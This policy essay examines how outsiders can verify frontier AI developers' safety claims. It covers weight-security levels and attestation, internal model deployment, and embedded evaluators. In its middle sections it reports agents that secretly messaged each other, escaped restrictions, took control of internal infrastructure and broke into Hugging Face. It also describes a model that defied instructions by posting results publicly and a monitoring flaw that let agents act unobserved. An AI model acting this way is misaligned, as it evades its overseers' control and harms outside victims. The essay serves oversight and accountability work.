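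Companies can also avoid liability by changing a strict promise before they break it, which is easier than writing a vague one. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Nolan that SB 53 basically asks a company to adopt a plan of its choice and be honest about it, "changing it as needed". A direct test of the objection would compare each company's framework from before 2026 with its later versions and count the promises whose violation an outsider could prove. If that number fell most at companies the law covers, liability would be a likely cause.

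Legislators could limit the problem by setting minimum content for frameworks. SB 53 already lets the Attorney General penalise a large developer that fails to publish a "compliant" framework, but almost any text on the ten topics complies. If the law required a framework to state when in training reviewers first examine a model, and how many employees may use it before then, a developer that wrote only "appropriate review" would break the law.

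The law could let developers choose these numbers or set them itself. If developers chose, one could let 5,000 employees use an unreviewed model, but customers and rivals would see that a competitor allowed only 20. If the law set a limit of 20, no developer could allow more, though an early limit might prove badly chosen. Letting developers choose seems better where practices are still changing quickly. A fixed limit makes more sense where customers have little reason to reward a better number, as with weight security.

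Companies might still hesitate to promise more than the minimum. The state could impose full penalties for breaking required promises but offer a safe harbour for accidental breaches of extra ones. The ban on false statements would cover both, so a company couldn't advertise an extra precaution it knew it wasn't taking.

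## Proving security without revealing it

A ban on false safety claims works only if someone can show that a claim is false, which is especially hard when the claim is about how well a company protects its model weights. Details that would settle the question, such as where the weights are and what sets off an alarm, could also help a thief. The company itself may not know how secure its weights are. The research organisation RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts about securing model weights and warns that most of the stealthiest intruders stay hidden for years. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the major state attacks they knew of never became public.

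A clean record is weak evidence of good security. Suppose a careless company has a 20% chance of having its model weights stolen in any year, a careful one has a 2% chance, and each notices only a quarter of such thefts. The careless company would still have a 95% chance of getting through a year without a known theft, compared with 99.5% for the careful one. A customer who initially thought a company was equally likely to be either kind would be only 51% sure it was careful after one clean year, and 56% sure after five.

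### What a certificate certifies

Companies that sell software to other businesses commonly offer them a SOC 2 report or an ISO certificate as evidence of security.

| | SOC 2 report | ISO 27001 certificate | ISO 42001 certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the assessor checks | Whether security controls meet criteria written by the US accountants' professional body | Whether the company has a working system for finding and managing security risks | Whether the company has a working system for managing its development or use of AI |
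| Who sets the scope | The company | The company | The company |
| What outsiders usually see | The full report, if they sign a confidentiality agreement | The certificate and a short description of its scope | The certificate and a short description of its scope |

For a SOC 2 Type 1 report, an accounting firm checks the design of a company's controls on a single date. For a Type 2 report, it also tests whether the controls worked over a period, often six to twelve months, so a Type 2 report is much better evidence. Under ISO 27001, the company chooses its own controls and must explain why it left out any on the standard's list. The certificate lasts three years, with a shorter check each year. ISO 42001 covers matters such as who is responsible for an AI system and how it might affect people, so it adds little evidence that the company can prevent theft.

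None of the three standards specifies which attacker the assessor should assume. An assessor might ask for proof that managers reviewed staff access every quarter, but wouldn't normally try to steal the weights. The scope can also leave out the weights. A company could have a clean SOC 2 report on its customer service while keeping its best model on research machines that the report doesn't cover.

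Certificates help rule out neglect, and a company that can't get one should explain why. But RAND points out that when companies define their own security requirements, they can reach very different ideas of what is enough. Compliance with FedRAMP High, the US government's strictest baseline for ordinary cloud services, is just one of about 40 measures in RAND's benchmark for resisting most state attacks.

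### RAND's five levels

RAND instead defines five security levels (SLs) by the attackers a system should be able to withstand, and lists the minimum measures it expects at each level.

| Level | Attackers it should withstand | Example of an added measure | Testing the benchmark adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Login with more than a password | Internal reviews |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic or moderate-effort attacks | Weights kept on servers, never on laptops | Compulsory external reviews |
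| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying them harder | Attacks by an elite outside team with access to designs and code |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave | Attempts to extract the weights |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network | An active search for unknown flaws |

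"SL4" can therefore mean that a company has taken the listed measures or that it could keep out the listed attackers. An assessor can check whether the measures are in place, but has to guess whether they would keep those attackers out. RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but not about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

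RAND also warns that its benchmarks are neither "a complete standard nor a compliance regime", so two assessors could apply them differently. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) begins to set more exact requirements for the top level, SL5. The March draft concentrates on work that takes years to prepare, such as building secure facilities. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet reach SL5, and the task force behind the draft wants to make it attainable by 2028 or 2029.

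No frontier developer appears to have had any of these levels independently confirmed. The watchdog site AI Lab Watch found that Google DeepMind's safety framework only recommended levels, from about SL2 to about SL4 depending on a model's abilities. Anthropic said it had implemented its own standard, meant to protect against "most attackers". Attack Surface AI's *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts frontier companies at roughly SL3, but that is a commentator's estimate. In *Security*, a talk hosted by the research group FAR.AI, the speaker said that developers sometimes still kept weights on researchers' laptops, which would fall short of SL2.

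The outside assessors companies now let in don't seem to be checking this either. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire will each examine how models behave or how well OpenAI tests and monitors them. It doesn't mention an assessment of how OpenAI protects its weights.

### Hired attackers and chips that answer questions

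In a penetration test, a company pays people to attack it under agreed rules. Reaching the model weights proves that a weakness exists, but the value of a failed attempt depends on how hard the testers tried. Thiergart and colleagues compare the attackers that SL5 should withstand to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. If those experts worked for two years, they would put in about 100,000 person-weeks. Five people testing for six weeks would put in 30, less than a three-thousandth as much.

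Testers can make up some of the difference with a head start. If the company gives them its source code and an ordinary employee's login, they can spend all six weeks on the inner defences, and failing to reach the weights is more convincing evidence of security. The company could publish how long the testers worked, where they started and whether they reached the weights, without describing their route.

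Security tests still miss attacks that their rules forbid. RAND lists 38 methods that could help someone steal weights, in nine categories that range from software flaws to bribery and armed break-ins, and notes that strength in one category doesn't make up for weakness in another. Few companies would let testers blackmail their engineers, so a good test result is little evidence of whether a spy could blackmail them.

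Hardware attestation lets a machine prove what software it runs. It works roughly like this:

1. The manufacturer builds a secret key into the chip.
2. When the machine starts, the chip calculates a fingerprint of the software, a short code that changes if the software does.
3. A checker sends the chip a random number.
4. The chip uses its key to sign the number and the fingerprint together. The random number stops the company from reusing an old answer.
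5. The checker verifies the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the approved software.

Of these proofs, attestation comes closest to proving security without revealing it, because nobody can feasibly reconstruct the software from its fingerprint. An auditor could privately inspect the code that handles a company's weights and approve its fingerprint. The company could then show every day that its machines had loaded the same code. But the auditor might have missed a flaw in the code, and a company would still pass if it kept another copy of the weights on an unlisted server.

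Today's chips also limit what attestation can prove. According to Thiergart and colleagues, Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on a protected area of the host computer's main processor to isolate memory and verify code, and manufacturers don't claim to protect against physical attacks. An intruder might also combine several permitted operations to get data out. Chipmakers need years to add better protections, so developers have to ask for them well in advance.

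A limit on outgoing data could support a simpler claim. If a model takes up 2 terabytes and the network sends out at most 100 kilobytes a second, copying the weights through it would take about 231 days. A company could publish that figure without explaining how it enforces the limit. A thief could still compress the weights to copy them faster, or carry them out on a disk. Some of RAND's experts considered such limits extremely useful, while others thought them ineffective and a serious obstacle to legitimate work.

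### A statement that is safe to publish

When OpenAI classified one of its own models as potentially dangerous in cybersecurity, the commentary site The State of AI complained that there was still nothing "a buyer can put in a risk file". For weight security, a hypothetical Developer A could give buyers this:

> Example Security Ltd used RAND's SL3 benchmark to assess how well Developer A protects its model weights. It examined every machine that stores or runs Developer A's two most capable models, one of which only staff can use. On September 30, 2026, Developer A met the benchmark with three open exceptions.

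An open exception is a requirement that the company has not yet met. The statement contains no technical detail, but a customer could compare it with one from a rival:

| | Developer A | Developer B | What a customer can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessor | Example Security Ltd | Its own security team | Only A's claim has outside support |
| Level | SL3 | SL3 | Neither claims to withstand state attackers |
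| Systems covered | Every machine with its two best models | The service that runs its public model | B may have left out its best model |
| Date | September 30, 2026 | June 30, 2025 | B's result may be out of date |
| Open exceptions | Three | None | B's count covers fewer systems, so it isn't necessarily better |

A customer who saw only the level and the number of exceptions would prefer B. If the customer saw all five facts, they would probably prefer A, or at least ask B why it left out its research machines. That would give B a reason to commission a wider assessment.

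The customer still wouldn't know how serious A's three exceptions are. One might be an overdue training course and another an unguarded copy of the weights. A could also lower the number by combining several exceptions into one. An assessor could reduce both problems by counting each unmet requirement separately and stating how many could let someone get to the weights. The statement would also need an assurance level, since the assessor might have relied mostly on A's documents.

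The statement also wouldn't show that nobody had already stolen the weights, or that nobody could misuse the models without stealing them. In April 2026, an unauthorised group reportedly reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview through access meant for a contractor, according to Attack Surface AI. A company's statement about its weights could still be true after such an incident, because people can use a model without copying it. A thief might also learn how Developer A trains its models and build a similar one. A later RAND report proposes separate security levels for this knowledge, which is harder to contain than weights because it is spread across code, documents and people's memories.

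### The dispute over secrecy

The best argument for secrecy is that thieves can read public statements too. If customers can tell that Developer B is less secure than Developer A, so can a foreign intelligence agency, which might then attack B. But saying nothing wouldn't protect B for long if its rivals published good results, because the agency, like a sceptical customer, could infer from B's silence that its security was weak.

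Whether publication makes theft more likely depends partly on how fast the weaker company improves. Suppose B has a 1% chance each month of having its weights stolen and, without outside pressure, would take three years to fix its defences. The chance of a theft in that time is about 30%. If publication doubles the monthly risk but pressure from customers gets the work done in one year, the chance falls to about 22%. Publication reduces the risk as long as B finishes within about 18 months. That seems realistic for a company below SL2, since SL2 is mostly established good practice, but less so for one trying to reach SL4, which may require changes to its data centres.

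A regulator could reduce the danger by letting a company keep a poor result private for a fixed period, such as six months, while it fixes the problems.

Supporters of publication reply that a company can disclose its security level without revealing how it reached that level. RAND has already published its lists of measures, and security chiefs from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the draft SL5 standard, though they don't necessarily endorse all of it. A thief who reads that a company meets SL3 learns only that it has probably done what a public document recommends. In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. By that standard, a company's defences should hold even if attackers know its security level.

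Kerckhoffs's rule doesn't justify publishing everything. An unrepaired flaw, a guard's timetable or the names of the engineers who can reach the weights would all help an attacker. Under RAND's SL4 benchmark, companies designate which details of their weight security are sensitive. But the number of people with access is much less useful to a thief than their names. Publishing it would help customers, since some of RAND's experts insisted that weights can't be secure unless at most a few dozen people have access.

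A fair test for a redaction is whether publishing the passage would make theft noticeably easier. The date of an assessment, its scope and the number of exceptions would usually be safe to publish. Passages that are merely embarrassing should stay in, but a company can easily cite "security reasons" for removing those too. Trade secrets make redactions harder to police. *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, an October 2026 Reuters report published in The Indian Express, cites a person familiar with past dealings who said that what companies regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what outsiders need to judge a model's risk.

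Companies can also change a report in ways that protect no secret. OpenAI altered the structure, tone and emphasis of a report on the Hugging Face attack and removed non-public data, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль вместо безопасности*, citing Reuters. The researchers said the main findings stayed the same. Removing the data may well have been justified, but it's hard to see how changing the tone would keep useful information from a thief.

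Only someone who has read the full text can judge whether a redaction was needed to stop a thief. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, it assessed the redactions on four criteria, including their scope and whether it agreed with the public reasons for them. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version of its February Risk Report.

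Anthropic has since given METR a clearer right to object. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that, under terms announced in October 2026, Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's findings, and that METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing what it hides. Newer evaluators get less freedom, and those in Anthropic's lowest tier need its approval to publish. OpenAI told Reuters that evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions. Readers can then learn that something is missing, but not whether the evaluator thought the company had a good reason to remove it.

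SB 53 appoints nobody to check redactions, but a security assessor with METR's rights could do so. The assessor could then add one sentence to Developer A's statement, saying that it had read everything the company withheld and whether it agreed with the company's reasons for withholding it.

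## Why the use of models inside the company is hard to observe

Internal deployment is harder to find than model weights, which an assessor can look for as files on particular machines. A public release has a date, a product page and paying customers who can test the model. Outsiders see none of this when a developer deploys a model to its own staff, even if thousands of copies are writing the company's code.

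Outsiders have reason to care about internal deployment because, as Brundage and colleagues note, a model can cause harm without ever reaching customers. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* acknowledges that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable.

The line between training, testing and use is also unclear. In training, a model attempts tasks and the developer adjusts it based on the results. In testing, the developer only measures the results, and in ordinary use, staff use the results in their work. In all three cases, an agent may spend days on the company's network with much the same tools, and could do much the same damage. But a rule about "internal use" may not cover training or testing.

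The model behind most of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face was an internal research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release (OpenAI, 2026). Its agents were taking a cybersecurity test at the time. Two months earlier, agents in OpenAI's training runs had begun leaving each other unauthorised messages. A developer could argue that tests and training runs like these are not internal use, and leave the incidents out of the confidential summaries it sends to California.

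### Where each tool misses

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a prototype comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the company's public models. But SB 53 requires a transparency report when a developer releases a new model, so it would never require one for this prototype. Even when a model is released, the report can come out weeks after staff started using the model.

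Tests before release can also come too late, and they may measure a safer version of the model than the one used internally. After the attack, OpenAI built a test of how often its agents break into infrastructure. It found that break-ins can be more than 100 times rarer when a model runs with the instructions and software of the public ChatGPT. Suppose an agent misbehaves in 20% of internal runs but 0.2% of runs as a public product. An outsider who tried the product 100 times would have an 18% chance of seeing the problem at least once.

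The Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence for its July 2026 scorecard on June 3. By then OpenAI's agents had been leaving messages for three weeks. Some staff had noticed, but the graders had no way of knowing. The institute can ask companies about internal deployment in its survey, but they can't report problems they haven't recognised.

Periodic audits miss what develops between visits. METR's Frontier Risk Report, which examined internal agents at four companies, covered February and March, but the first of the messages dates from May 12. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. A later auditor can still read the logs, but has to know which ones to read.

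### How the public learned of the Hugging Face attack

Most of these dates come from OpenAI's own technical report.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew, and what they did |
|---|---|---|
| May 12–26 | Agents in training runs leave each other messages and get unauthorised internet access | An OpenAI team notices some of this around May 26 |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool flags unusual activity during a cybersecurity test | On-call staff at OpenAI let the test continue |
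| July 5 | Another alert leads staff to find that agents have taken control of an internal software service | OpenAI takes the service offline, then resumes testing on July 7 |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detects the intrusion and cuts off access |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces the attack | The public learns of it, but not whose agents were responsible |
| July 19–20 | A new alert leads OpenAI to connect its agents to the attack | OpenAI tells Hugging Face |
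| July 21 | OpenAI announces its role | The public learns whose agents they were |
| August 5 | OpenAI describes the events of May and June at a security conference | The public learns that the problem began earlier |
| August 26 | OpenAI and outside investigators publish separate reports | The public can compare two accounts |

Hugging Face, the victim, announced the attack first but couldn't identify the attacker. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) states that it didn't know which model had powered the agents. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer checking on its own data. On July 20, OpenAI contacted it again about stolen credentials that OpenAI's investigators had found, and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them. Willison (2026) calls this his favourite detail in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*.

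OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several earlier warnings, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Even after July 5, the leaders responsible for incident response didn't realise how significant the agents' messages were. A regulator reading the company's summaries could hardly have known more than those leaders did.

The public found out because the agents attacked a company that was watching for intruders and was willing to announce what it found. On July 19, agents also gained extensive control over parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. No outsider seems to have noticed until OpenAI disclosed it.

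Victims outside the company don't always notice incidents either. In June, an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics, but the government didn't learn of it until September.

### A pause that outsiders didn't notice

On July 20, the day it connected its agents to Hugging Face, OpenAI also disclosed that it had paused internal use of another model. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the company had trained this model to work on its own for very long periods and given a limited number of staff access to it. The model then misbehaved in ways that OpenAI's existing tests had not captured.

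In one case, OpenAI told a hidden model to post its results only to an internal Slack channel. The model spent an hour finding a way around its restrictions, then posted the results on a public website. OpenAI soon closed the post, but other people working on the same problem had already seen it and used the method in their own record-breaking entries. They could see the model's work, but presumably could not tell that it had disobeyed its instructions by publishing it.

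OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures, and added a monitor that looks at a whole sequence of actions and can interrupt it. OpenAI then replayed a small set of the earlier situations and found that the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, though it gave no figures. When it published this account, staff had been using the model again for several weeks. It didn't give the dates of the pause, so outsiders can't tell how long the model ran without the new safeguards.

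OpenAI handled the problem responsibly and deserves credit for describing it. But a rival that had no such monitoring, or that kept its model running after similar failures, would have looked the same from outside.

### What investigators could and couldn't see

Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety nonprofits, spent six days at OpenAI between July 29 and August 16. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), sets out the terms of their visit unusually clearly.

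| Subject | What they could examine | What they couldn't |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' messages | More than 70,000 messages and files from the main message board | Some messages that agents sent by other routes |
| Agents' work | About 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' original reasoning | Events before June 26 or after July 13 |
| Models | GPT-5.6 Sol | The research prototype, which OpenAI had locked away |
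| Company systems | Data that OpenAI supplied, some of it on request | The systems themselves |
| Staff and decisions | Nine researchers' answers to questions | Whether OpenAI's safeguards, investigation and planned fixes were any good |

For the first two of the investigators' three visits, OpenAI gave them about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators pointed out that this data was incomplete, OpenAI gave them a much larger set, which it had found by searching for any agent that had used the message board. The investigators then estimated that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

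The extra data and time let the investigators correct mistakes. They had thought that "PHASEONE" was a stage in one of the agents' projects. On the third visit they learned that it was the name of an agent, usually one that had organised much of the work. If they had stopped after the planned two days, they would have seen about a fifth of the transcripts and misunderstood who was in charge.

The July 13 cut-off also excluded the days when agents took control of parts of OpenAI's infrastructure. That control might have let the agents alter the messages the investigators later read. Wijk and colleagues thought this unlikely but couldn't rule it out.

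According to The Decoder, METR has said that a thorough investigation would need the ability to run every model involved, complete transcripts, interviews with staff, and searches of the training data for similar behaviour. At OpenAI the investigators had most of the transcripts and some interviews, but they couldn't run the main model, and their remit didn't include how its behaviour arose in training. Their report is therefore good evidence of what the agents did that week, but not of how often such things had happened before.

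### Numbers that companies could publish

A company could make internal deployment easier to compare by publishing a few figures every three months, without describing its models or its defences.

| Measure | What the company would publish | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time in internal use | Days since each model's first use, including models it never releases | The company could start counting only when testing ends |
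| Agents and permissions | The most agents running at once, and how many could reach the internet or change important code | Agents may get past their limits |
| Monitoring | Share of agents' actions checked, and time from an alert to a decision | The company could count short sessions and long ones equally |
| Incidents | Number at each level of severity, including in training and tests | A company that looks less carefully finds fewer |
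| Automated AI research | Share of computing power that agents use for AI research | The company could leave out experiments that agents start |

Readers could calculate Claude Mythos Preview's six weeks of internal use only because Anthropic gave both dates. OpenAI's prototype had no release date, so a figure covering only released models would have left out the model that caused most of the damage.

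When companies publish what their AI agents are allowed to do, they should also report whether any person or agent has got past those limits. In OpenAI's July tests, none of the tens of thousands of agents was supposed to communicate with the others, but about 1,200 did. A published list of the agents' permissions would have described a safe arrangement.

A company's monitoring coverage depends on whether it counts sessions or actions. Suppose staff start 9,900 short sessions of 20 agent actions each and 100 long ones of 5,000 each. A developer that monitors only the short sessions covers 99% of sessions but 28% of actions, and it misses the long runs, where OpenAI found its new failures.

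High monitoring coverage isn't enough if nobody acts on the alerts. OpenAI's monitoring tool worked on June 27, but the company didn't end the tests for good until July 20. Agents may also be able to hide what they do. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that METR and Redwood found a flaw that could have let agents keep hundreds of actions unmonitored. The pilot ended on August 11, but the public didn't hear about it until October 22, in a broad summary of a 61-page private report. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes.

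Incident counts need a common unit. The Hugging Face attack could count as one incident, as 700 (one for each misbehaving agent), or as several (one for each service broken into). The clearest approach would be to count it once and also report the number of agents and outside victims.

The last measure may soon become law in California. Recommendations from an expert panel, which Governor Newsom released in November, would require developers to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development, according to CalMatters. An auditor could check this more easily than most claims about internal use, because computing power is expensive and developers already track it. But someone would have to define which uses count. If agents use 10% of a company's computing power to write code and plan experiments, and the experiments use another 40%, the company could report either 10%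 or 50%.

### The companies' own automation figures

Anthropic and OpenAI already publish claims about how much of their research is done by AI. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development work, up from under 1% in February. It acknowledged that it had used its own models to make the ratings.

The reported increase in the share of work led by Claude is more convincing than the August figure itself. If the rating model wrongly credited Claude with 5% of the work that people had led, the true figure for August would be about 22%. But the same error would have produced a figure of at least 5% in February, when Anthropic reported under 1%. If the method stayed the same, this error can't explain much of the increase unless it became more common as the work changed. An outsider could test that by having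 people rate a random sample of work from both months without knowing which month each piece came from.

In *Research acceleration*, also from September, OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can do, under human direction, well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI chose this definition and judged for itself whether it had met the goal. Over half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed a person to intervene, according to Help Net Security. Readers can't compare OpenAI's claim with Anthropic's 26%, because OpenAI reports a milestone and Anthropic reports a share of its work.

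It is also unclear whether a company would want to overstate or understate its internal use of models. A high figure may impress investors, but a low one may help the company avoid regulation, since California's panel also wants the state to be able to limit the use of AI to design AI.

METR found similar problems in the evidence behind Anthropic's February Risk Report. It criticised the staff survey for its small sample and the framing of its question, and cited its own earlier research showing how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. It also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. A regularly published percentage would help address that objection, because readers could see the change before the company announced crossing a threshold.

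### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator works inside a developer for months with access to its systems and staff, so has a better chance of seeing internal use of models as it happens. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to hosting such evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged on September 12 to do the same. Amodei said the evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", according to The Indian Express.

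Anthropic first named Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic will pay for this work directly and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

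In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees laptops, office space and access roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams. CNA reports that they still cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that Anthropic is encouraging staff to share information with the researchers as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks.

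OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on November 16. The table compares two of them with two of Anthropic's.

| Evaluator and host | What it examines | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | Its own findings, with narrow redactions that it can publicly question |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The August Risk Report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons | Only what Anthropic approves |
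| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could covertly work against the company, and whether they have tried to during internal use | Two reports, from which OpenAI can ask to remove confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | No results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

METR will also examine misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Goodfire will study the inner workings of its models. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the AI blogger thezvi, welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the terms fall well short of Altman's pledge. Apollo's team will stay for four months and Transluce's for six weeks. They cannot access the company's Slack, and OpenAI limits whom they can talk to. None of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

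That criticism seems right for internal deployment. Apollo's question about internal use is a good one, and the answer to it may be the first of its kind. But if Transluce found that OpenAI had tested an internal-only model badly, it couldn't tell the public, and outsiders have no other way to examine those models. OpenAI describes the agreements as a first phase and plans a longer assessment by Transluce in early 2027, so the terms could improve.

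### Secrecy, privacy and dependence

Companies worry that evaluators will carry their secrets to rivals. The Indian Express reports that they have discussed having employees observe evaluators at work and barring an evaluator from working at two developers at once. Such a ban would protect secrets but make comparison harder, because no evaluator could see inside more than one company at a time. An evaluation organisation could instead keep a separate team at each developer and have all the teams use the same definitions. Publishing the figures would reveal less than publishing the companies' research plans. If a developer considers the exact share of computing power it uses for automated research too revealing, it could publish a range, such as 10% to 20%.

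Staff privacy also makes internal use hard to observe, because the records contain what employees typed, including their mistakes and possibly complaints about managers. Evaluators can usually work with records that have the names removed, though in a team of five it may still be easy to tell who wrote what. The measures above describe what agents do, so they can be published without exposing any employee.

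Staff may fear their employer's reaction if they speak openly to evaluators. OpenAI dismissed three employees in October for what it called breaches of its rules on sensitive information. According to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of them believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. One said that former colleagues now feared searches of their personal phones. Whoever is right, staff who believe this will tell evaluators less. METR has proposed private interviews, which would help. But Apollo's agreement prevents it from publishing what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

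Six people also can't watch everything. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues that large banks get teams of resident examiners and decades of established procedure. If each of the 1,300 transcripts from one attack contained three million tokens, or about 2.25 million words, six people reading full time at 250 words a minute would need more than 15 years to read them. Evaluators will have to rely on AI for most of the reading. They could make better use of their own time by staging incidents to see whether the company's monitors catch them, and by checking how the company calculates the figures it publishes.

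The hardest problem is that evaluators can stay only with the company's goodwill. Wijk and colleagues admit that they were wary of discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in again, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. An evaluator who works in the company's offices every day has more to lose than a visitor, and may also come to like the people there.

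A fixed term would reduce this pressure, particularly if the company had to announce and explain any decision to end an evaluator's access early. Customers and staff would then notice when a company did so, and a rival that had kept its evaluators could point out the difference.
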